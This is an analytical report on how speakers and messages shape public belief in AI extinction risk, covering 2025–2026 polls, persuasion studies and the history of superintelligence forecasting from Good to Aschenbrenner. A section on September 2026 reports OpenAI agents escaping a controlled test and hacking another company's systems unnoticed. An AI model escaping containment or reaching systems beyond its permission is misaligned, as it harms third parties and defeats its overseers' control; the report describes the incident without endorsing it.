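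Another problem is that the Observatory counted a message as effective for any participant whose percentage went up, and ineffective for everyone else. If 40% of a group changed their answers at random, half of them upwards, this method would record 20% of the group as persuaded when nobody had been. The average change is a better measure, because random rises and falls cancel out.

The informal poll suggests that people often change their answers. In its main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate after reading an argument and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by only 1.3 percentage points. People who used a slider changed their answers more often than people who typed a number or chose a range, probably because few could return the slider to exactly the same place. One participant rated an argument quite compelling (4 out of 5) and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

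In the poll's small first round, the pollsters printed counterarguments below each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Different people took part in each round and the pollsters did not assign them at random, so this is only a hint that rebuttals matter. If they do, a news report that gives a critic the last word could leave readers less convinced than before.

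One of the most effective items in the Observatory's study was a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking, and readers of the results disagreed about why it worked. One credited Hawking's reputation as a genius whom few people saw as politically divisive. Another credited the smooth delivery of James Barrat, a writer who also appears in the clip. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because the clip differed from the other items in its speakers, words and length.

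*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives more detail about who changed their minds. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. A moderator then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the change varied widely depending on how much people already knew about the arguments.

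| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Two explanations fit this pattern equally well. The arguments may have persuaded newcomers because they were hearing them for the first time, while the experts had already taken them into account. Or newcomers, who are least able to check Soares's claims, may have trusted him because he runs a research institute and was speaking at Harvard. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to give some newcomers the same talk from a speaker with less impressive credentials.

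The event also lacked a control group, and only two of the ten experts changed their answers, far too few to show a trend. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people who found the talk eye-opening may have decided they had known little beforehand. That alone would make newcomers look easier to persuade. Respondents answered in ranges, so a move from 59% to 61% would have counted as 20 points. Soares wrote the study with the moderator, Greg Kestin, and both presumably hoped the event would go well.

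Most of the audience already took the danger seriously before Soares spoke. Its median answer was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5%. A sceptical audience might change its answers more, because its estimates would start lower, or less, because it would not trust the speaker.

### Which messages people call compelling

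Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. There were three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this fifteen times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall.

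This method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important. But one theme must come last, even if people find all six persuasive. The test also didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. A respondent who is certain that superintelligence will arrive within five years could still choose the message about jobs every time, because she can imagine calling her representative about her son losing his job but doesn't know what to ask for about superintelligence.

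The informal poll shows that a message's appeal can differ greatly from its effect on belief. As a control, the pollsters included an argument that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, presumably because they thought it was a good argument about music, but it came third from the bottom at raising estimates of catastrophe. A researcher who had recorded only the ratings would have mistaken it for one of the best ways to warn the public about extinction.

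The low score for existential risk gives a campaigner who wants signatures a good reason to talk about jobs, but it is weak evidence that the public rejects forecasts of superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues offer their own explanations for the score, including people's reluctance to think about death, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these apply to AI.

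### Comparing speaker and message

Brodeur and colleagues varied the speaker and the message in the same experiment, which makes the two effects easiest to compare. Changing the message had an effect of about 50 points, and changing the speaker about 2. However, the two messages pointed in opposite directions, while most readers would consider both sources acceptable. If theixperiment had compared Oppenheimer with Pravda, and a forecast of 8% energy savings with one of 10%, the speaker would probably have mattered more. The size of each effect depends on how large a change the experimenter makes, and there is no natural unit for comparing a change of speaker with a change of message.

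Experiments would be more informative if they tested realistic contrasts rather than extreme ones. Someone who follows the news might hear a forecast of superintelligence by 2028 or by 2045, from a company head, an academic or a campaigner. Menon and Zhang's results suggest that which date she hears would have little effect on her concern or her politics. Who makes the forecast could have a larger effect if she distrusts one of the speakers as much as the Yale students distrusted Pravda, but almost none if she regards them all as experts of some kind.

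People seem to take a general impression from a message as well as its specific claim. Brodeur and colleagues found that the unfavourable paragraph, which discussed only energy and emissions, also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 10 points. The favourable paragraph had no detectable effect on those expectations. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, reading any forecast of job losses raised concern, but the year it gave made no clear difference. If people treat forecasts of superintelligence the same way, they may remember that someone thinks AI will become very powerful or dangerous but forget whether the date was 2027 or 2040, and forecasters' disputes over a few years would have little effect on what most of their audience believes.

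### A direct test

An experiment could measure how the speaker affects belief in superintelligence forecasts by showing everyone the same forecast, such as a 50% chance by 2036, with a clear definition of superintelligence. The researchers would randomly vary the name above it, using, for example, the head of an AI company, a prize-winning academic or a forecasting panel, and would leave one version unsigned. Comparing the signed versions with the unsigned one would help show whether a famous name increases belief or a suspect one reduces it, which Hovland and Weiss had no way to tell.

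Half of each group should see only the forecast, and the other half should also see the reasons for it. If the speaker's name affects belief only when the reasons are missing, people are using the speaker as a substitute for an argument they have not heard. If the name matters just as much when people see the reasons, they may be unable to judge the argument, or they may doubt its facts. Asking separately whether they followed the argument and whether they believe its facts would help to distinguish these two explanations.

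The main question should be how likely participants think it is that superintelligence will exist by 2036. Separate questions should cover harm, concern and policy, and participants should also rate the speaker's expertise and honesty. Researchers could collect everyone's starting estimates several days earlier, among unrelated questions, as Hovland and Weiss did, so that participants would be less likely to guess the purpose. They should ask again after four weeks to see whether any effect of the speaker lasts.

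Such a study would need about 7,000 people. Eight groups would read a forecast attributed to one of three people or left unsigned, with or without reasons, and a ninth would read no forecast. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting whether reasons shrink the speaker effect by that amount takes twice as many people per group, because researchers must compare two differences, each with its own random error. They would need to recruit still more to allow for people who don't return after four weeks. In the 1951 experiment, only 61 of the 223 Yale students who took part in some phase attended every session.

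Comparing speakers honestly is difficult because researchers should not attribute an invented forecast to a real person, and real speakers rarely use identical words. One exception is a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Researchers could truthfully show one group the company heads' names and another group the scientists' names. The statement contains no date or probability, so this would test belief in a warning rather than a forecast. To test belief in a forecast, researchers could write one in a single sentence, ask several well-known people to endorse it, and name only those who agreed.

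## Whom the public trusts on AI, and how it takes warnings from the companies

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but most also worry about a danger that some of those leaders warn of. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The two figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must have given both answers.

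People who distrust AI companies may still share the fears that company heads voice, which is odd if people accept warnings only from speakers they trust. A company head's warning may convince them because it seems to go against his interest. They may fear AI because they distrust the companies that build it. Or incidents involving AI may have frightened them, and they would be worried whoever had spoken. All three explanations are about fear of harm rather than belief that superintelligence is coming. Pollsters have rarely asked whether people expect it, or when.

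### The warnings of September 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

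On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea, as Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports. President Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax, according to the Polish report Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*

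The next day Public First, a London firm, began polling Americans for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the poll's main results. Polls by Ipsos, for Reuters, and by Quinnipiac followed within two weeks. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample and dates for the Quinnipiac poll.

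| Pollster | Dates in September | Adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% say moderate or higher |
| Ipsos | 17–20 | 1,277 | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

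CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In early October the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The figure in the headline of Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) comes from the same poll.

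The 63% in the Politico poll combines the 17% who said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, the 20% who called the risk significant and the 26% who called it moderate. Another 15% thought the risk very small and 7% saw none. A journalist could therefore truthfully write that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans fear extinction from AI, depending on which answers she counted. "Moderate" also has no fixed meaning. One person may use it for a 2% chance, because the outcome would be so bad, and another may use it for 40%. Quinnipiac's question is even easier to agree with, because it is about whether future systems "could potentially" threaten survival.

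People can also think extinction is likely and give it little attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In it, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Most of them, 25% of all respondents, did not list AI among their two most important issues, and only about 2% did. Since 6% of all respondents listed AI, most of those who listed it must have had another concern, perhaps jobs.

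### Whom people trust

Many Americans distrust AI companies as well as their leaders. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. In another 2026 poll, by Gallup and Bentley University, only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, Semafor reports. The 15-point gap between Quinnipiac's 74% and Pew's 59% doesn't show that trust fell, because Pew asked about companies and Quinnipiac about their leaders. A person may respect a company's engineers but not its chief executive.

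In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, a larger share than doubted the companies. Some of the distrust of companies may therefore be distrust of large institutions in general, and we may learn little from it about how people take a particular warning.

The public appears to trust scientists more than the companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine how AI develops. They ranked international scientific organisations first, then national regulators, independent scientific organisations and the companies. The order was the same for "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, so this is one of the few findings on trust that concern something close to superintelligence. But the question was about who should have power over AI, and a respondent could want scientists to make the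 decisions and still think that company researchers, who see unreleased systems, know more about when superintelligence will arrive.

This matters in September's case because Coxon and Hubinger are researchers, and Quinnipiac asked only about leaders. Someone with no trust in Amodei may still have believed Coxon, who worked for him and left. If many people did, that would partly explain the puzzle.

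### Warnings that seem to go against the speaker's interest

A car maker is easier to believe when it announces a fault in its brakes than when it praises them. Listeners can usually attribute the praise to a wish to sell cars, but they may see no reason for the company to admit a fault that doesn't exist. Similarly, people who would ignore Amodei if he promised a cure for cancer might listen when he says his own industry should slow down.

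In a Public First poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% said the warnings are marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. If we combine these results with Quinnipiac's, at least 24% of Americans think the leaders are sincere but don't trust them (50 + 74 − 100). This figure is rough because the two polls surveyed different samples about ten days apart.

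People can believe AI companies' warnings and still distrust the leaders who give them. When pollsters ask about trust in those leaders, people may consider how the leaders behave as well as whether they are honest. Similarly, a passenger may believe a driver who says he is going too fast, and want someone else to drive for that reason.

A person can think Amodei is sincere and still think he is wrong, so Landymore goes too far in concluding from the poll that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". A better test would compare the level of worry among the half who think the leaders are sincere with that among the 26% who call the warnings marketing. If the first group were no more worried, belief in the leaders' sincerity could hardly be what convinces people. Even if it were much more worried, the cause would be unclear, because people who already fear AI may find it easier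 to believe that Amodei does too.

It's also unclear how far the September warnings went against the companies' interests. Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply came weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's statement as either a terrible gaffe or calculated "fear marketing". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that almost every version of the companies' message sounds suspicious. People ask why the companies are racing to build AI if it may become vastly more powerful, and critics see hypocrisy or advertising when they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on speeding up.

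Altman himself had made this accusation earlier in the year, when Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a cybersecurity tool it considered too powerful for wide release. He called the decision "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company Middle East. In September he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026), a Russian report, recounts that he also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. A company gives something up by postponing a listing, so that statement is harder to dismiss as marketing than a warning alone. A call for every company to slow down falls between the two, because none would lose ground to its rivals if all complied.

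Coxon made a more obvious sacrifice by giving up his job. He insisted that his post was not a marketing ploy, but Interia reports that some commentators were unconvinced. No pollster seems to have asked people separately about him and about Amodei. The speaker experiments don't show whether people would judge the two differently either. Hovland and Weiss, for example, did not vary whether a source argued for or against its own interest.

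### Distrust as a reason for fear

People may instead be frightened because they distrust the companies. Someone who thinks AI companies will neglect safety can conclude, without a warning from Amodei, that they might cause a disaster. The 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm held a similar view. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

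Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. This fits the idea that people's fear is mostly about who controls AI, although "humans" could mean criminals or foreign governments as easily as company heads. It also suggests that many Americans do not share Hubinger's fear of a superintelligence that nobody can control, though they may agree with him that AI could be deadly.

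Much of the resentment of the industry has other sources. Opinion on the data centres that run AI had been split evenly three ways, but it turned in February and March 2026 and a majority came to oppose them, according to Fortune (2026). By September, 77% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. In August, weeks before Coxon resigned, 30% of Americans said they were angry about AI, up from 19% in late 2024, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Someone who is furious about their electricity bill may be readier to believe the worst about AI. They may also give a gloomy answer to any question about it, and a pollster would then count them as fearing extinction even if they had hardly thought about it.

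Quinnipiac's published totals don't show whether distrust and fear go together. In the poll, 74% of Americans distrusted the leaders and 73% were concerned about human survival, but the overlap between the two groups could be anywhere from 47% to 73% of Americans. It would be 47% if everyone who trusted the leaders was concerned, about 54% if trust and concern were unrelated (0.74 × 0.73), and 73% if everyone who was concerned also distrusted the leaders.

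Even a strong link would not show which came first. Fast Company Middle East attributes AI's poor image partly to what the companies and their leaders say. Their warnings may have caused both belief in the danger and distrust of the companies. If a leader says that his product might kill everyone and keeps building it, listeners may believe him and trust him less as a result.

### Incidents, warnings and the timing of the polls

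People might also have reacted mainly to what AI systems did. OpenAI's agents had hacked into another company, which is easier to grasp than an argument about a future superintelligence. To separate the effect of an incident like this from the effect of warnings, a pollster would have to ask the same question before the incident, between the incident and the first warning, and after the warnings. Nobody appears to have done this with a question about extinction. By the time Public First asked its question, Americans had heard about the hack, the resignation and Amodei's essay within a few weeks of one another.

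The event and the speaker are also hard to separate in principle. Most people knew about the escaped agents only because OpenAI and journalists told them. OpenAI's disclosure was both news of an incident and a statement by a company with good reason to be embarrassed by it. Anyone who doubted all statements from AI companies would have had reason to doubt that one too.

Two pollsters did repeat broader questions. Ipsos found that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since it began asking in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin on the difference is about 4 points (√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2), so chance alone could explain the rise.

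Quinnipiac University's figures changed even less. In its March poll of 1,397 adults, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53% did. Allowing for sampling error in both polls, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. So the summer's incidents and September's warnings cannot have made people much more pessimistic about AI in their daily lives. But this question is a poor test of whether people fear for human survival, because someone may become more afraid of extinction and still expect AI to help with everyday tasks.

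The larger change came earlier. The share expecting more harm than good in daily life was 44% in April 2025 and rose 11 points over the next year, before OpenAI's agents escaped or Coxon resigned. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Gallup and Bentley also found that, after two years of improving attitudes, nearly 4 in 10 Americans said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. The warnings of September 2026 came too late to have caused most of this worsening of attitudes.

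Comparisons between pollsters are less reliable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of Americans held that view in February, and the AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Among those who chose a speed in Pew's survey, 75% said too quickly (63 ÷ 84). Depending on which Pew figure is used, the share either held steady or fell by about 10 points during a year of alarming news. The difference in wording is a more likely explanation for the lower figure than a real fall.

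In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People who follow AI closely hear more about both incidents and warnings, so the gap does not show which of the two worries them.

The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, about its poll. He worried most about losing his job to driverless trucks, and he mentioned the film *Terminator* when he talked about the danger of machines killing people. He need not have got that idea from a company head or a recent incident, and he is probably not unusual in having had it for years.

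Trump had dismissed the danger, so his voters offer a rough test of whether supporters follow a speaker who plays down the risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) found that 60% of his 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. In each group, 17% thought it almost certain. Most of Trump's voters evidently did not adopt his view, although more of them might have been worried if he had joined the warnings.

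Trump may have had more influence on Republicans' views about the pace of development. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in October, after Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown, the figures were about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. But the two pollsters used different wording, and Quinnipiac had already found a large party gap in March, when 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI.

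Public First also asked its questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Irtafax's Ukrainian summary, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), reports that between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. American politics and electricity bills therefore cannot be the main reason for the fear. The survey does not help to separate the effect of the hack from that of the warnings, because news of both could have reached all six countries before it began.

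### Fear of harm and belief that superintelligence is near

These answers don't show how many people expect superintelligence soon. Ingrid, who thinks superintelligence by 2040 is unlikely, would probably be among the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll who are concerned about human survival. Her neighbour, who expects it and looks forward to it, would probably be among the 25% who are not.

Hubinger's warning was about the next decade, but the questions pollsters asked in September about destruction gave no time frame. A respondent who told Public First that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity could have been thinking of 2030 or 2300. The polls therefore show that many Americans accept some version of the warning, but not whether they accept its timing.

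Pollsters have asked few questions about what AI will be able to do, though these are more relevant to forecasts of superintelligence. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo, most expected AI to surpass the abilities of ordinary people, according to Android Central. Such an AI would roughly meet the DeepMind researchers' definition of AGI but fall far short of superintelligence.

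The question in the 2024 Swedish survey named superintelligence but covered only the uncontrollable kind. A third of respondents answered that it will come, so the share of Swedes who expected superintelligence of any kind could be higher or lower than that.

Quinnipiac's March poll is the closest measure of how the public sees the speed of AI progress. It found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% more slowly. People who are surprised by the pace have some reason to move their forecasts earlier, but Quinnipiac did not ask what they had expected. Someone who once thought machines would never write a decent letter could be surprised by today's chatbots and still expect superintelligence to be centuries away.

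## The schools of thought behind the forecasts and how each reaches a date

Forecasters who give a date for superintelligence disagree about what sets the pace of progress. Some track the price of computing power, others the size of the largest AI systems or the length of the tasks those systems can finish. Some sceptics think progress depends on an idea nobody has had yet, while others think hospitals, courts and factories will adopt AI at their own pace, however fast research moves. Many people hold a mixture of these views, and most who forecast superintelligence rely partly on the oldest of them, the intelligence explosion.

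### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

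Good thought the step from human-level intelligence to far beyond it would be short. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He gave no calculation for either claim and labelled the second as mainly his opinion.

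Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). His forecast was "based largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He knew that enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year forecast for three decades, so he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

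Vinge also described how he could be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of that. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every eighteen months, closing a thousandfold gap takes 10 doublings, or 15 years, and closing a gap of ten billion takes 33 doublings, or 50 years. Vinge thought that if the gap was the larger one, the explosion might never happen, because hardware would stop improving once engineers could no longer automate its design.

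Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about what happens after machines reach human level. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to one chapter for an online reading group, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. Suppose engineers raise a system's score from 100 by 10 points a year. At some point the system starts to do most of the engineering itself, which Bostrom calls the crossover, and from then on the effort grows with the score. At 200 points the system would put in twice the effort and gain 20 points a year, provided that improvements were no harder to find. If they had become twice as hard to find, it would still gain 10 points a year, and if they had become four times as hard, only 5. More generally, if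 effort is proportional to intelligence *I* and difficulty to *I* raised to the power *k*, then

growth per year ∝ *I*^(1 − *k*)

Growth is exponential when *k* is 0 and steady when *k* is 1, and it keeps slowing when *k* is greater than 1. Nobody has a reliable value of *k* for AI research.

Bostrom thought a machine of human ability would stay easy to improve for a while, partly because it could quickly read the whole internet and its owners could buy it more hardware. He concluded that going from there to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years. A comment under the guide objects that developers would have used both advantages long before machines reached human level. This proved correct, since language models were trained on much of the internet while they were still poor at arithmetic.

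The guide also shows how weak the feedback can be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, they would save 0.05% of their time. Google DeepMind reported a larger effect in May 2025, when AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, sped up part of Gemini's training and cut the total training time by 1%. That is far from an intelligence explosion, but the figure is nearly a year and a half old. AI companies have since handed much more of their research to AI systems, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to how strong the feedback is today.

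The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't give a starting date. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that he had no strong opinion about when human-level machines would arrive. He cited a survey of researchers that gave even odds by 2050, and added that it could be much sooner or very much later. Someone who accepts every step of the argument therefore still needs another school to estimate when the explosion will begin.

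### Hardware extrapolation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied many of those dates. His core assumption in *Power and Presence* (1998) is that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. He thought the history of AI supported this. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he points out that general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second. When researchers got faster machines in the 1990s, programs began to recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country.

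Moravec estimated how much computing power a mind needs by starting with the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job robot-vision programs can imitate. The retina handles about ten images a second and checks each one for edges and movement at a million points. A program needs about 100 instructions for each check.

10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so if the rest of it works as efficiently, matching it takes

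1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's computing power for chess was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the check is weak, because Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov and could have found a tenth or a hundredth plausible too.

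To reach a date, Moravec asked when a $1,000 machine would be powerful enough to imitate one person, because he thought nobody would waste a supercomputer on that. AI programs had about 500 MIPS in 1998, and Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* gives a similar figure for a $1,600 laptop of the time. Going from 500 MIPS to 100 million MIPS is a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | When computers had improved at that pace, according to Moravec | Years needed | Cheap machines match the brain in |
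|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Late 1990s | 17.6 | 2015 or 2016 |
| 18 months | 1980s | 26.4 | 2024 |
| 24 months | From the war to 1980 | 35.2 | 2033 |

Moravec's answer was the 2020s, or "before 2030". He said this followed from the present rate, but a twelve-month doubling time would imply an earlier date.

The doubling time matters more than the estimate of the brain's computing power. A tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or 5 years if each takes eighteen months. Moravec raised his own estimate a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that he began in the 1970s with a trillion operations a second, and thought a project on the scale of the Moon landings could reach it in about ten years. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain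 tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. The hundredfold increase accounts for only about ten years of the delay in his forecast. Most of the rest came from giving up on a crash programme and waiting until a home computer would be powerful enough.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as his low estimate and got a high estimate of about 10¹⁷ by counting the signals that pass between neurons. He projected that the best supercomputers would reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. But he warned that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, could not support predictions more than about fifteen years ahead, a limit that part of his range exceeded.

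The inventor Ray Kurzweil believes that the doubling time keeps shrinking. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he writes that computer speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year when he wrote. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, complains that people expect the future to be much like the present. He puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Even so, the *Singularity is Near Appendix* (2005) projects that $1,000 will buy the computing power of one brain by about 2023 and of ten billion brains by about 2049. Going from one brain to ten billion requires 33 doublings in 26 years, or one every nine or ten months.

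Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, is for the "Singularity", when machine intelligence transforms civilisation. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he assumes that people will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, and that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s. A year's new computers would then perform 10²⁶ calculations a second, about as many as all human brains together. By the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, so a year's new computers would have a billion times the power of all human brains. He dates the Singularity to that point, but he could have picked a million times instead, which at the pace in his appendix would make the date about eight years earlier. In an interview with Science Friday about a later book, he kept to 2045, and to 2029 for a machine that can pass as human in conversation.

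John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, rejected the whole approach. He thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked theory. He joked that the missing breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Kurzweil acknowledges in Edge's *The Singularity* that people dispute the software more than the hardware. Moravec also allowed time for software in *Rise of the Robots*, where he predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after cheap computers matched the brain.

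Graphics cards that cost between one and two thousand dollars now perform roughly 50 to 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to Moravec's figure, but nobody can run a human-level mind on one. The most capable systems are trained in data centres that cost billions, so the price of a home computer no longer seems the right quantity to track. Moravec partly foresaw this. He imagined supercomputers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots, learning from huge sets of examples and passing on what they had learned.

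### Scaling optimism

Scaling optimists also extrapolate computing power, but they measure how much is used to train the largest AI systems and ignore the size of the brain. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, gave the view its best-known statement in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision, and that simpler methods that could use more computing power had eventually beaten those programs. If he is right, researchers don't need to understand intelligence in detail to build it.

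A year later Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI turned this into a measurable trend in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell smoothly as they added computing power:

loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. A thousand times as much cuts it by about 29%. The trend held over several orders of magnitude, so a company could predict the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it. But nobody can tell from the loss whether a model will be able to run a laboratory or prove a theorem. To get a date, forecasters have to add a second trend that connects computing power to ability.

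In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school pupil. Training runs were using about three times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms were making that power go about three times as far, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. He expected another jump of the same size by 2027 and thought it would plausibly produce AI that could do the work of an AI researcher. Spending can't grow this fast for long, and he thought progress would slow in the 2030s if the jump fell short. His forecast therefore puts a lot of probability on a few years and spreads the rest over a long period afterward.

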